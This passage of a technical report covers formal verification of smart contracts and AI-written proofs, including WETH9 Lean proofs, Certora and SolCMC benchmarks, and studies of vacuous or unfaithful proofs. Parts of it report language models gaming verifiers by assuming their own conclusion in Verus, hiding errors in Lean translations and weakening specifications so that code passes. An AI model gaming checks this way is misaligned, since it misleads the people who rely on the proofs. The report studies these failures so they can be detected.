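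Baek works on deployed bytecode, including the wrapped ether contract WETH9, which holds about 2.16 million ether. An untrusted program proposes a structured reading of the bytes, and Lean's kernel checks the reading against them. For WETH9, Baek proves that after any sequence of valid blocks, the balances in storage match those in a simple ledger after the same successful calls. The proof covers the deposit rule. The theorem assumes that the storage slots used in that sequence do not collide, which anyone can check by calculating the hashes. This is a weaker assumption than that hashes never collide.

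Baek also proves that a holder whose account has no contract code can withdraw their ether if the transaction meets the stated conditions, and the theorem gives the exact amount of gas used. Withdrawing a balance of one wei, the smallest unit of ether, uses 21,204 + 13,940 − 4,800 = 30,344 gas. The formula gave the correct amount for all 3,748 real withdrawals that Baek checked. This is evidence that the description of the machine is right, which a proof that assumes the description cannot provide.

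These results also have limits. The WETH9 theorem assumes that an invariant holds in the starting state, and Baek has not checked that the live contract's storage satisfies it. The theorems cover only the versions of Ethereum's rules in force since May 2025, and not the next upgrade. Such proofs are also long, with about 15,000 lines of Lean for WETH9's 3,124 bytes, but proofs of this length are now practical because language-model agents can write them, as they did for both sets here.

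### Where the automatic tools approximate

To handle loops, Certora users can supply an invariant, which the prover checks, or set a maximum number of iterations. When a tool reaches the maximum, it can report that the limit is too low or assume that no real run goes past it. Under that assumption, if a contract that pays a list of people passes the check, the result covers only lists short enough to process within the maximum.

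If a function is too complicated for the prover, the user can replace it with a *summary*, such as "returns some number". The prover can check that the summary describes the function, but Certora notes that users sometimes skip this check for flexibility. If they do, a wrong summary can make a false property pass.

Users also edit the contract itself. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu, 2025) examined two of Certora's audit reports. In six cases the prover had run on a version of the contract that disabled delegate calls, which run another contract's code on the caller's own storage. The reports did not mention the change, and the paper found that the properties failed for the original contract.

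Solvers handle sums of unknowns well but products of unknowns poorly, such as the product of a market maker's two reserves. No algorithm can solve all problems with such products when the unknowns can be whole numbers of any size. Machine integers have a limited range, but it is far too large to try every value.

Even formulas made only of true-or-false variables can be hard to solve. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can solve all of them efficiently (the P versus NP question), but Certora notes that modern solvers often handle formulas with thousands of variables in seconds.

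Certora and SolCMC both ignore the cost of gas and overlook some ways that a contract can receive ether. A contract with no function for receiving ether can still get some, for example when another contract destroys itself and names it as the beneficiary. Bartoletti and colleagues gave Certora a contract that does nothing and the false claim that its ether balance never changes. Certora checked the claim only after each of the contract's own functions, so it passed the claim. Other false passes come from calls to unknown contracts, which can call back before the first call has finished.

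### How often the tools answer, and how often they are right

Bartoletti and colleagues built their 2024 benchmark from several versions of each contract, some correct and some with deliberate bugs, and worked out by hand which properties each version satisfies. They ran SolCMC with two different solvers, Z3 and Eldarica. The results for the 323 combinations of contract and property were:

| Outcome | Certora | SolCMC (Z3) | SolCMC (Eldarica) |
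|---|---|---|---|
| Property not expressible | 60 | 153 | 153 |
| No answer | 0 | 22 | 5 |
| Correct pass | 97 | 86 | 88 |
| Correct alarm | 94 | 49 | 54 |
| False pass | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| False alarm | 65 | 11 | 16 |

Certora gave the right answer in 59% of the cases and SolCMC in 42–44%. Most of that difference comes from properties that users could not express in SolCMC. About 41% of Certora's alarms were false, compared with 7% of its passes. False alarms are expected because Certora also considers states that the contract can never reach.

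The 2025 study used a larger dataset and tested 667 tasks from it. Bartoletti and colleagues could express 74% of them for Certora and 38% for SolCMC. Certora gave an answer on 73% and SolCMC on 31%. SolCMC did worst on the more realistic contracts. For a simplified lending market, the researchers could express only 4% of the tasks for SolCMC, and it answered none.

In this study, 58 of Certora's 254 passes (23%) and 14 of SolCMC's 86 (16%) were wrong. These rates are high for tools meant to give guarantees. They probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers chose many properties that depend on obscure features of Ethereum, where the tools' simplifications matter most. However, attackers look for those same features. A pass from either tool is good evidence that the rule holds, but it is not a guarantee.

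### What the rules can express

All four families can state the deposit rule, and all can state invariants. They differ on properties about what people are able to do.

To check that a function never reverts, a SolCMC user might write an assertion that calls the function and fails if the call reverts. But this makes the contract itself the caller. Bartoletti and colleagues give the example of a function that passes this check even though it reverts for every caller except the contract. Certora can observe reverts directly, as in the rule for wrapped ether. It can also describe a fixed number of consecutive calls, which is awkward in SolCMC, but it can't describe a sequence of arbitrary length.

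Neither can express *liquidity*, the property that money can always be withdrawn. Consider a contract that pays out on request until its owner freezes it. Liquidity requires that in every state the contract can reach, some user can make a call that withdraws the money. Certora has one kind of rule for "this holds in every run" and another for "there is a run where this holds", but liquidity combines the two. The "every run" version fails even for good contracts, because someone can always ask for more than the contract holds. The "some run" version passes for the freezable contract, because withdrawals work before the owner freezes it. Liquidity is a *strategic* property, one about what a user can achieve whatever state others have left the contract in. The research tool Solvent can check some strategic properties, but only for a restricted part of Solidity.

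The 2024 benchmark also includes properties about fairness, probability and contests between users and adversaries, none of which existing Solidity verifiers seem able to check. These verifiers also cannot check in general whether someone could profit by placing a transaction just ahead of another person's.

A proof assistant does not have this restriction, since its users can state any property they can define mathematically. For example, Baek proves an economic property of a Uniswap V2 trading pair, namely that the reserves behind each share, measured by their geometric mean, fall only when the protocol takes its fee. The theorem assumes that the two traded tokens report their balances reasonably, and no theorem shows that any real token does. The limit here is the work of describing everything the property depends on, which for questions about profit includes prices and other people's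 choices.

### What detectors find in generated contracts

The best-known measurements of AI-written contracts come from *bug detectors* such as Slither, which search code for patterns that often cause trouble. Unlike verification tools, they don't check the code against a specification of what the contract should do. A bug detector could report no problem in a `deposit` function that overwrites the old balance, because it has no rule that the balance should rise by the amount sent.

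In *Vulnerability Assessment of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts in Ethereum*, presented in October 2025, Vella, Cinà and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder write contracts from prompts derived from public ones. The paper mentions 250 contracts, and its percentages imply 250 from each model. At first, 55% of GPT-4's contracts and 18% of DeepSeek-Coder's failed to compile. The researchers fixed small errors by hand, which reduced the figures to 36% and 16%. Of the contracts that then compiled, Slither reported vulnerabilities in about 44% of GPT-4's and 69% of DeepSeek-Coder's.

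They also ran Mythril for up to 20 minutes per contract. It uses symbolic execution but looks for standard weaknesses instead of checking the contract's own rules. It reported 64 problems in GPT-4's contracts and 130 in DeepSeek-Coder's. In each set, more than half were *reentrancy* problems, where an outside contract calls back in before a function has finished.

A warning does not always mean that an attack exists. Vella and colleagues give the example of a game, written by DeepSeek-Coder, in which players buy miners. They argue that an attacker could get a miner for free, because a miner that nobody has set up has a price of zero. But the function they print first rejects any miner whose price is zero, so this attack would fail there.

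Do, Sohrabi and Hassan (2026) ran a larger study, *Evaluating the Vulnerability Landscape of LLM-Generated Smart Contracts*. They reduced contracts with known weaknesses to descriptions of their purpose, then had a language model turn these into 34 prompts in the style of a junior developer. Three models each generated a contract from every prompt about ten times. The prompts didn't ask for secure code, and the models had no chance to revise their output. The researchers checked the resulting 1,033 contracts only with Slither.

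They count a contract as vulnerable if Slither reports at least one problem of low, medium or high severity. By that standard, 47.4% of GPT-4.1's contracts were vulnerable, 53.2% of Gemini 2.5's and more than 75% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Most of the problems were minor. Dividing the number of high-severity findings by the number of contracts shows that at most 7% of GPT-4.1's contracts had a high-severity problem, 11% of Gemini's and 5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet therefore had the fewest serious findings per contract, despite having the largest share of vulnerable contracts. Sonnet also wrote much longer contracts, averaging 222 lines against 33 for GPT-4.1. Per thousand lines, Slither reported about 8 problems in Sonnet's code, 14 in Gemini's and 20 in GPT-4.1's.

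Both studies show that developers should not deploy such code unchecked, but they don't reliably show how often current models make exploitable mistakes. All the models tested are more than a year old, and neither study checked whether a contract did what its prompt asked. Do and colleagues acknowledge that Slither cannot detect weaknesses that depend on markets, such as those that flash loans exploit. An earlier evaluation, cited by Bartoletti and colleagues, found that five detectors could have prevented only about 12% of the financial damage in a set of real attacks. Most of the remaining damage came from errors in the contracts' logic, which a tool can find only if someone has written down what the contract is supposed to do.

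## Whether language models can write the proofs

Proving a real program correct used to take specialists years. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel that Tolmach and Klaus put at about 8,700 lines of C. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) reports that its engineers spent roughly ten times as long on the proofs as on design and implementation. They wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C, or at least 170,000 lines for a fairly small program. Few smart contracts would ever be proved correct if it took this much work.

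Tools have long automated part of proof writing. Langley describes F*, a language that passes its proof obligations to an SMT solver. This works in simple cases, but an awkward obligation can keep the solver running for hours, and regular users learn to write code it can handle. A language model can instead read why an attempt failed and try a different argument.

### The generate-check-repair loop

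Usually, a language model writes a program, a specification and a proof, and passes them to a checker. If the checker rejects the proof, it returns an error message, often with the step it could not prove. The model revises its work until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out.

Take the faulty token contract from the start of the report, in which Ada doubles her money by sending tokens to herself. Suppose a model describes the effect of such a transfer in Lean and tries to prove that it leaves her balance unchanged:

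```lean
def selfTransfer (b n : Nat) : Nat := b + n

theorem unchanged (b n : Nat) (h : n ≤ b) : selfTransfer b n = b := by
  unfold selfTransfer
  omega
```

Here b is the balance and n the amount. The faulty code computes the credit before the debit, so the final balance is b + n. The assumption `h` is that the sender has enough tokens, which the contract's `require` line ensures. The last two lines are the proof, which replaces `selfTransfer` with its definition and calls `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic.

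Lean rejects this, because `omega` cannot prove that b + n = b. That equation is true only when n is 0, so no other proof would work either, and the model has to change the code. If it moves the debit back to its proper place, the first line becomes:

```lean
def selfTransfer (b n : Nat) : Nat := (b - n) + n
```

The same proof now succeeds. It needs the assumption `h` because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero. With a balance of 3 and a transfer of 5, the formula would give 0 + 5 = 5.

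The error message did not show whether the proof, the code or the specification was at fault. The model could also have gotten Lean to accept the proof by adding the assumption that n = 0, which would have left Ada's trick in place. Someone other than the prover therefore has to control the statement.

A real contract produces many obligations like this one. Programs called *verification condition generators* derive them from the code and its specification. The Lean project (2026) lists several that work with its proof assistant, including Aeneas, which translates programs written in Rust. The project also says that this approach has not yet scaled well in proof assistants, and that researchers had found the same problem in Rocq, a similar proof assistant.

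Some projects add steps to the loop so that the proof is about the right program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had the model Opus 5.5 translate functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, line by line. Before proving anything, they compared each translation's results with those of the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A function counted only after an agent that had not written it reviewed and accepted the work.

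One of these functions calculates how many numbers a range contains. For example, counting from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3 gives four numbers (0, 3, 6 and 9), and the formula gives 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4. The Lean copy also wraps around at 2^64, as the original's machine arithmetic does, because errors are most likely at such limits. Every proof about the function assumes that the step is not zero, which the original code asserts.

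By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review, about 16% of the code the project aims to cover. The work also produced 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 described ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. Andrews and Zhang give the example of an object that changes a dictionary while the dictionary is searching for it. Reentrancy attacks on smart contracts have the same structure, since outside code runs in the middle of an operation and changes the data the operation relies on.

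*Towards Trustworthy Smart Contract Synthesis* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) presents LeVer, a loop of this kind for contracts. Its agents write a contract from a description in ordinary language, translate it into Lean and verify it there. They also attack the contract, repair any faults they find and repeat the process. The attacks help because they don't depend on the Lean translation. If the translation omits the possibility of a callback, for example, a proof will not reveal the omission, but an attack that uses a callback might. Only the proof covers every input, however, because the attacks test only the cases the agents try.

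### Why the author of a proof need not be trustworthy

Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 by multiplying, no matter who found the factors. Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean*, a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Cameron Freer, that a Lean proof works in a similar way.

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. The kernel works out the expression's type and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement. The kernel applies this check whether the procedure `omega` or a language model constructed the expression. Even if the model reasons badly or tries to deceive its users, a correct kernel will reject an expression that doesn't prove the statement.

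Langley points out that once the statement is right, the contents of the proof hardly matter, as long as a proof exists. This suits language models, whose proofs can be long, repetitive and unreadable but still valid. But Langley adds that someone has to repair the proof when the program changes, which is easier if it has a sensible structure, and that a complicated proof can make the checker use enormous amounts of memory. A model can make repair easier by writing a new proof, but that doesn't solve the memory problem.

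A worthless proof can also pass the kernel when the kernel works correctly. An author can add an *axiom*, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, or fill a gap with the placeholder `sorry`, which has the same effect. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem uses, so anyone who checks the list can easily detect these tricks. An author can also prove a different statement from the one requested.

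The approved specifications in the Signal project by Chaudhuri and colleagues guard against such a substitution. The agents used them to prove *forward secrecy*, which means that stealing today's keys does not expose yesterday's messages, and *post-compromise security*, which means that a conversation can become secure again after keys are stolen. The proofs apply to the machine code of Signal's unmodified reference implementation.

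### Proofs for 123 libraries

The largest test of proof writing so far is a study that Anthropic and the company Theorem published on 22 October 2026. It used libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. A fuzz test has an *entry point*, a short piece of code that passes any string of bytes to the library, for instance as an image to decode. The test fails if the program crashes. Anthropic describes the study as turning such tests into proofs.

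EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude produced proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. Each proof shows that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could never try more than a negligible fraction of them. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years, even though these libraries already had fuzz tests.

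Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines, or about 750,000 for each entry point. Keles puts the total at a billion lines and says Claude wrote them in Rocq. Nobody could review either amount, but the checker makes human review unnecessary.

The guarantee for the 123 verified libraries covers only the chosen entry points, so a program that uses a library's other functions may still crash it. It applies only to the libraries as compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a comparatively simple instruction set, and run in a model of the Linux operating system. Most desktop computers and servers run x86 code, which a compiler generates separately and could get wrong even if the RISC-V code is correct.

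The Signal proofs concern AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of ARM processors, but work on other processors has begun. Leip (2026) announced a proof that covers a whole x86 program running under Linux, in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind. It comes from a collaboration that combines frontier models with guidance from human experts. He says x86 is much harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V, but far more real systems use it.

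The most important limit for smart contracts is that the property covers only crashes. Every fuzz test has the same specification, that the program must not crash, which allowed one study to cover 123 unrelated libraries. An image decoder that returned a black square for every file would satisfy it. So would the faulty token contract, because Ada's self-transfer finishes without an error. A proof that rules out her trick needs a specification of what that particular contract should do with people's money.

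### How much the models can prove

Other projects show that the length of a proof is no longer a serious obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematics is far deeper than anything in a token contract, but the theorem's statement is one line long and mathematicians agree on what it means. The Signal proofs, by contrast, are meaningful only if thousands of lines of specifications and machine description are correct.

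Benchmarks test writing a specification separately from writing a program and proving that it meets the specification. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post on LessWrong, describes CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems in Lean. The model first has to write a specification that matches a hidden reference version, then write a program and prove that the program meets the specification. The hidden reference stops a model from passing with a specification so weak that almost any program would satisfy it. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research papers, reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code set a new standard on CLEVER, with high success rates both at writing specifications and at the whole task.

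Scores are also high for proving existing statements. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* gives results for the company's own system of that name. Aleph solved 94% of 100 VeriSoftBench tasks, which come from real software projects, compared with 69% for the rival system Aristotle and 65% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On Verina, another verification benchmark, Aleph scored 100% and Aristotle 96.8%. But Aleph solved only 27 of 55 Lean formalisation problems, and no other system the company lists did better.

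The best evidence for smart contracts comes from two projects described earlier, in which agents wrote refinement proofs for 35 production contracts and proved Baek's theorems about wrapped ether. The theorems are about deployed or deployable bytecode and describe what the contracts do, so they are more informative than a high benchmark score. Researchers chose the theorems in both projects. Keles observes that people now ask less often how to prove something about a program and more often what they can prove about it.

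### Asking a language model for the verdict

An easier approach is to skip the proof and ask a language model whether the property holds. Bartoletti and colleagues tested this on the dataset they used to compare Certora and SolCMC. It has five contracts, from a 28-line bank to a 303-line lending market modelled on Aave. For each contract, they wrote 9 to 17 versions by hand, many with deliberate bugs, and a list of properties in ordinary English. Pairing the versions with the properties gave 2,034 tasks, and they used the same 667 of these for GPT-5.

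GPT-5 received a contract and a property. It had to say whether the property held in every state the contract can reach, explain why, and give a sequence of transactions as a counterexample if the property failed. Its instructions were to ignore gas, as both verification tools do. It could answer "unknown" but rarely did.

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's "holds" verdicts that were right with the share of the properties that hold that it recognised. GPT-5 scored 92% overall and above 86% on every contract. GPT-4 scored 25 to 30 points lower, and its explanations were often vague or wrong. GPT-5 did better than each verification tool on the properties that the tool could express. Its own score was about as high on the remaining properties, which were often harder.

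GPT-5 also required less preparation, whereas the researchers had to revise their Certora specifications repeatedly before the prover accepted some true properties. GPT-5 still rarely approved a false property, which is the most dangerous kind of mistake. The researchers also ran it on properties from two of Certora's commercial audits. It classified most of them correctly and found places where the formal rule did not match its English description.

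GPT-5's surprisingly good results on the lending market, the most complex contract, need caution. The researchers explain that they changed this contract more conservatively to be sure of the right answers, so many properties had the same answer in most versions. A model that understood the ordinary lending market could therefore score well without noticing the changes. GPT-5 did worst on a contract that splits payments between shareholders, which uses loops and multiplies unknown quantities.

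GPT-5's accuracy was also about 92%, so more than 50 of its 667 verdicts were wrong. If a contract needs 20 properties checked and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 verdicts are right is 0.92^20, or about 19%. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and current models are much stronger, so they would probably do better. But unlike a Lean proof, even a much better model's verdict can't be confirmed without redoing the reasoning.

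### Turning "violated" into something checkable

Bartoletti and Lipparini use a small bank contract to illustrate the half of this problem that has a solution. Users deposit ether and receive credits, and `withdraw` reduces the caller's credits before it sends the ether back. The property to check is that a withdrawal never changes anyone else's credits.

GPT-5 answered that the property is false, even though `withdraw` updates only the caller's entry, and explained how an attack would work. Contract A has 10 credits and contract B has none. When A withdraws, the bank sends it ether, which triggers A's receiving function. That function calls B, and B deposits 1 ether in the bank. By the time the withdrawal ends, B has 1 credit. Certora accepts the property. SolCMC returns "unknown" with one solver and "false" with the other, without a counterexample.

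The explanation is right, but it does not give the full code of A and B, and nobody has confirmed that the transactions would have the predicted effect. Bartoletti and Lipparini's tool, Neuroforger, makes the model fill in the details and then runs the result. The user writes a test with blanks, which can be numbers, transactions or entire contracts, and with assertions that describe a violation.

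For the token contract, the property could be that a transfer never raises the sender's balance. Suppose Ada holds all 10 tokens. Written in the style of Neuroforger's language, the core of the test is:

```solidity
abstract address to;
abstract uint256 amount;

uint256 before = token.balanceOf(ada);
vm.prank(ada);   // the next call comes from Ada
token.transfer(to, amount);
assert(token.balanceOf(ada) > before);
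```

The word `abstract` marks the blanks. Neuroforger then goes through these steps:

1. GPT-5 proposes something for each blank.
2. A type check confirms that each proposal is of the right kind, such as a number where the test needs a number. In the prototype, the user does this by hand.
3. Forge, the test runner in the Foundry toolkit, executes the completed test.
4. If every assertion holds, the tool reports a certified violation. Otherwise it tells GPT-5 what went wrong and asks for another proposal.

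If GPT-5 suggests sending 10 tokens to Bob, Ada's balance falls to 0 and the assertion fails. If it suggests sending 50, the call reverts. If it suggests that Ada send 10 to herself, the faulty contract raises her balance to 20 and the assertion holds, so the violation is certain. It doesn't matter that a language model suggested the transfer, because the result can be checked by running it, just as proposed factors of 8,051 can be checked by multiplying them.

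The certificate still depends on the test being realistic. Forge can give an account any balance and make a call appear to come from any address. A test that let the model impersonate the bank could pass even if no real attacker could carry out the same steps.

### Why "no violation" has no such witness

When the model runs out of attempts, Neuroforger returns "true?", with a question mark. Let V(x) mean that the choice x of values, transactions and contracts violates the property. The two possible verdicts are:

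- violated: there is some x for which V(x) is true;
- not violated: V(x) is false for every x.

A single x that violates the property is enough to establish the first claim, and running the test with that x shows whether it does. A run that doesn't violate the property rules out only that x. Even the small token test has 2^160 possible addresses and 2^256 possible amounts, or about 10^125 combinations. A test that also leaves transactions or contracts blank has far more.

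The second verdict needs an argument that covers every case, which a proof provides. The two methods therefore work well together, because one agent can look for a violation while another looks for a proof, and the user can check whichever result arrives first. Sometimes both searches will fail, and the user still won't know whether a violation exists.

A failed search is stronger evidence when the searcher is better, so "true?" becomes more reassuring as models improve. But Category Labs argues that there is little reason to think frontier models have found all or even most of the bugs in the well-tested code they have examined. Its engineers work on a blockchain where transactions cannot be reversed, so one remaining bug could lose users' funds.

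A single run also cannot demonstrate some violations. To refute liquidity, the property that someone can always withdraw the money, a tool must show that a state exists in which no call would withdraw it. For the contract whose owner can freeze it, a test can freeze the contract and show that one attempted withdrawal reverts, but showing that every other call would fail too still requires a proof.

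## Whether the proof is about the right program and the right property

A proof is useful only if three conditions hold that a proof checker does not test: its model matches the code, its property is the one users wanted, and the software that runs the code behaves as the proof assumes.

### The model and the code

TLA+ is a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once, such as a database spread over several servers. Engineers write the system's variables and permitted steps, and a model checker searches the reachable states for one that breaks a rule. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write such descriptions from real code. Its eleven systems range from a lock of about 200 lines to an election procedure of more than 5,000.

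The benchmark scores each description on whether it is valid TLA+, whether the model checker can run it, whether it conforms to the code, and whether it satisfies rules the real system should obey. To measure conformance, the researchers add logging to the real program, run it, and check whether the description allows each recorded step.

The same team reports results for newer language models in SIGOPS's *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+*. Most scored close to 100% on syntax, but the leading ones averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on the rules. The team had earlier asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database whose servers use the Raft protocol to agree on the order of changes. Claude's description looked polished and ran without errors, but it was essentially the one in the appendix of the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd's code.

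Claude Sonnet also made two specific mistakes in describing ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates servers and lets them elect a leader. When a server changes its vote, the real program overwrites the old vote, but Sonnet's description kept both, which could distort a later count. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the real server moves to round 2 and then processes the message. Sonnet's description did not let the server process the message, so the description could never reach states that the real system enters in every election.

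A description that includes states the real system never enters tends to cause false alarms, because the model checker finds failures in those states. Leaving out states that the system does enter is more dangerous, because the proof doesn't cover them.

The 46% is for language models on their own. The SIGOPS article says that coding agents, which can explore the code and run tools, are already much stronger, and that the team's specialised agent, Specula, gets full marks for conformance and the rules. *Specula* (2026) reports that the agent found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, and that the researchers reproduced all of them in the real code. Reproducing a bug shows that it is real, but not that the description is right in the places where the agent found nothing. Comparing a description with recorded runs is also only testing. In one run, a lock operation never executed, so the researchers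 had nothing to compare its description with.

Tolmach and Klaus prefer fixed translation rules to a language model's reading of the code, and point out that such rules can themselves be proved correct. The proof establishes that translation preserves the meaning of each language construct, such as an assignment or a loop, and then extends this to whole programs by induction on their structure. The C compiler CompCert has a proof of this kind. Engineers who instead write a simplified model by hand need a separate argument that it covers all the code's relevant behaviour. Tolmach and Klaus say that AI-written formalisations tend to skip this step.

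Comparing the formal model with the original program on generated inputs (*differential fuzzing*) is easier, but how much it catches depends on the inputs. Suppose a language model translates the faulty token contract into Lean but makes self-transfers leave the balance unchanged, as they should. A proof about the translation would succeed, but Ada could still double her money on the blockchain. A fuzzer that picks addresses at random from all possible ones would almost certainly miss the difference, because the sender and recipient would almost never match. If it picks from only ten addresses, each transfer has a one in ten chance of being a self-transfer, so the chance that 50 transfers include none is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

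It is easier to ensure that a proof is about the program that actually runs for smart contracts than for most software, because tools such as KEVM start from the bytecode on the blockchain, so nobody has to trust a language model's interpretation of the source code. But if users replace a difficult function with an unchecked summary, the proof may no longer describe the program that runs.

### Proofs that establish nothing

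A *vacuous proof* passes the checker but establishes little or nothing about the program. In one kind, the assumptions can never hold. Suppose a rule for the token's `transfer` function covers only successful calls in which `amount` is greater than the sender's balance. The contract rejects every call with such an amount, so the rule has no cases to check and passes whatever it requires, even for Ada's faulty version.

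Language models can introduce impossible assumptions without anyone intending it. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, took correct steps from worked mathematics, altered each one to make it wrong, and had language models translate both versions into Lean. A faithful translation of a wrong step should be a false statement. One correct step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 9 × 5 = 45. The researchers changed 45 to 51, and Kimina, a model trained for such translation, produced this:

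```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

Here `ℕ` makes x a natural number, so the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9 and so on, and none of them is 5. Since the assumption `h` is impossible, any conclusion follows from it, and Lean will accept a proof of the false equation. When Kimina translated the correct step, it correctly made x a real number.

The benchmark contains 12,784 such pairs. An automatic prover tries to prove or refute each translation, and if it can prove the translation of a wrong step, the translation has hidden the error. All four specialised models often hid errors. On the three harder sets of problems, the one that handled correct steps best also hid errors most often. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training models to produce statements that can be proved. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2,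 hid errors much less often.

The test cannot detect every unfaithful translation. As the researchers note, a translator that turned every correct step into 0 = 0 and every wrong one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

The generate-check-repair loop can also remove an error that it should have preserved. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a common case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix and so multiplied two matrices with incompatible dimensions. Lean would not compile that statement, so the loop corrected it until it compiled, although the system was told to keep the student's meaning even when it was wrong. A loop that translates a contract could likewise remove a bug from the translation while the bug remains in the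 contract.

A proof can also assume its own conclusion. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) gives an example for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A function should return true exactly when every number in a list is below a threshold. It goes through the list and returns false if it finds a number at or above the threshold. Just before the function returns true, a language model inserted an `assume` statement that every number is below the threshold, which is what the model had to prove.

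The code in this example happens to be correct, but Verus would also have accepted a version that returned false only for numbers strictly above the threshold. That version would wrongly return true for a list containing just 5 and a threshold of 5. The researchers catch this by checking whether the language model added assumptions to the original program. Assumptions can be harder to spot in supporting lemmas. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found lemmas that relied on unverified functions and hid weakened specifications, yet Verus reported them as verified.

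Completely empty specifications seem to be fairly rare. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 AI-written programs that Verus had accepted. Verus could prove that the precondition was always false or the postcondition always true in only 104 of them, about 1.5%. Specifications that constrain the program, but not enough, are a much bigger problem.

### Specifications that leave something out

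Vempaty and colleagues separate three places where verified code can fail, which they call surfaces. Surface A is whether the verifier accepts the program, surface B is whether the program's postcondition refers to the separately written specification, and surface C is whether that specification captures what the user wanted. In their example, the program finds the largest number in a list, and the specification is called `MaxCorrect`. A postcondition that never mentions `MaxCorrect` fails at surface B, and a `MaxCorrect` that accepts any non-negative number fails at surface C.

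To measure the gap between A and B, they had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 simple programming problems ten times each, using another team's published prompt. The model wrote its solutions in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, which accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 attempts. Of the accepted programs, only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the specification, 3.4% had a postcondition that did not, and 94.7% had no postcondition.

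The prompt largely explains this. Its example contained a function with no postcondition and a list of expected results. Dafny assumes these results are correct during verification and checks them only when the program runs. So for most of these programs, Dafny proved basic facts, such as that the code terminates, but nothing general about whether it gives the right answer.

Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference does not make a proof empty. For example, their check would reject the postcondition `r == 2 * x`, even though it fully describes a function that doubles a number. A missing postcondition does not make the code wrong either, since 92.6% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests.

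The gap between B and C appeared in the team's own system, which rejects any component whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. On one set of Rust problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) did. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests could also explain the failures, and the researchers did not determine how often each did. A program can also be correct even though its specification is too weak to establish that. Of the 1,316 programs from the second set that were verified and passed the tests, only 535 passed a stricter check that included running the postcondition on wrong answers.

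*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests specification writing in isolation, using 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. It illustrates the possible mistakes with a simple search program, which must return the first position of a given number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Mistake in the specification | A case that exposes it |
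|---|---|
| Requires each number to be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| Does not require the list to be sorted | It accepts the invalid list 3, 2, 3 |
| Does not allow the answer −1 | It rejects the right answer when 24 is not in the list |
| Requires only that the position contains the number | It accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

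The first mistake is easy to overlook because the proof succeeds but doesn't cover lists with repeated numbers, and a user who reads only "verified" won't know that. The second and third can make a correct program fail verification, but that failure is visible. The last lets the verifier approve a wrong program.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Two other leading closed models scored 51–58%, and three open ones scored 21–26%. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current ones probably do better. Writing the specification was often harder than writing the program, and this result may last longer than the scores. Among 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, it wrote a correct program for 153.

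Asking a language model to review specifications helps only somewhat. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own work, it approved 49 of 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested each generated specification and compared it with a reference version. Of the 7,081 accepted programs, 42.3% passed all the checks and 53.5% failed at least one. Over half of these failures were only failed attempts to prove that the two specifications matched, so some of those specifications may have been correct. The researchers mostly used older models, such as GPT-4o.

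Sometimes the reference was wrong. The reference for a function that finds the smallest number in a list did not require the answer to be in the list, so for 5, 3 and 7 it would have accepted −100. The 11 AI-written versions that were accepted all included this requirement. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 of the 762 references as suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36 of them. So a specification can be wrong even after a research team has published it as the standard for others, though these counts don't show how many of the other references are bad.

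### The proof and the software underneath
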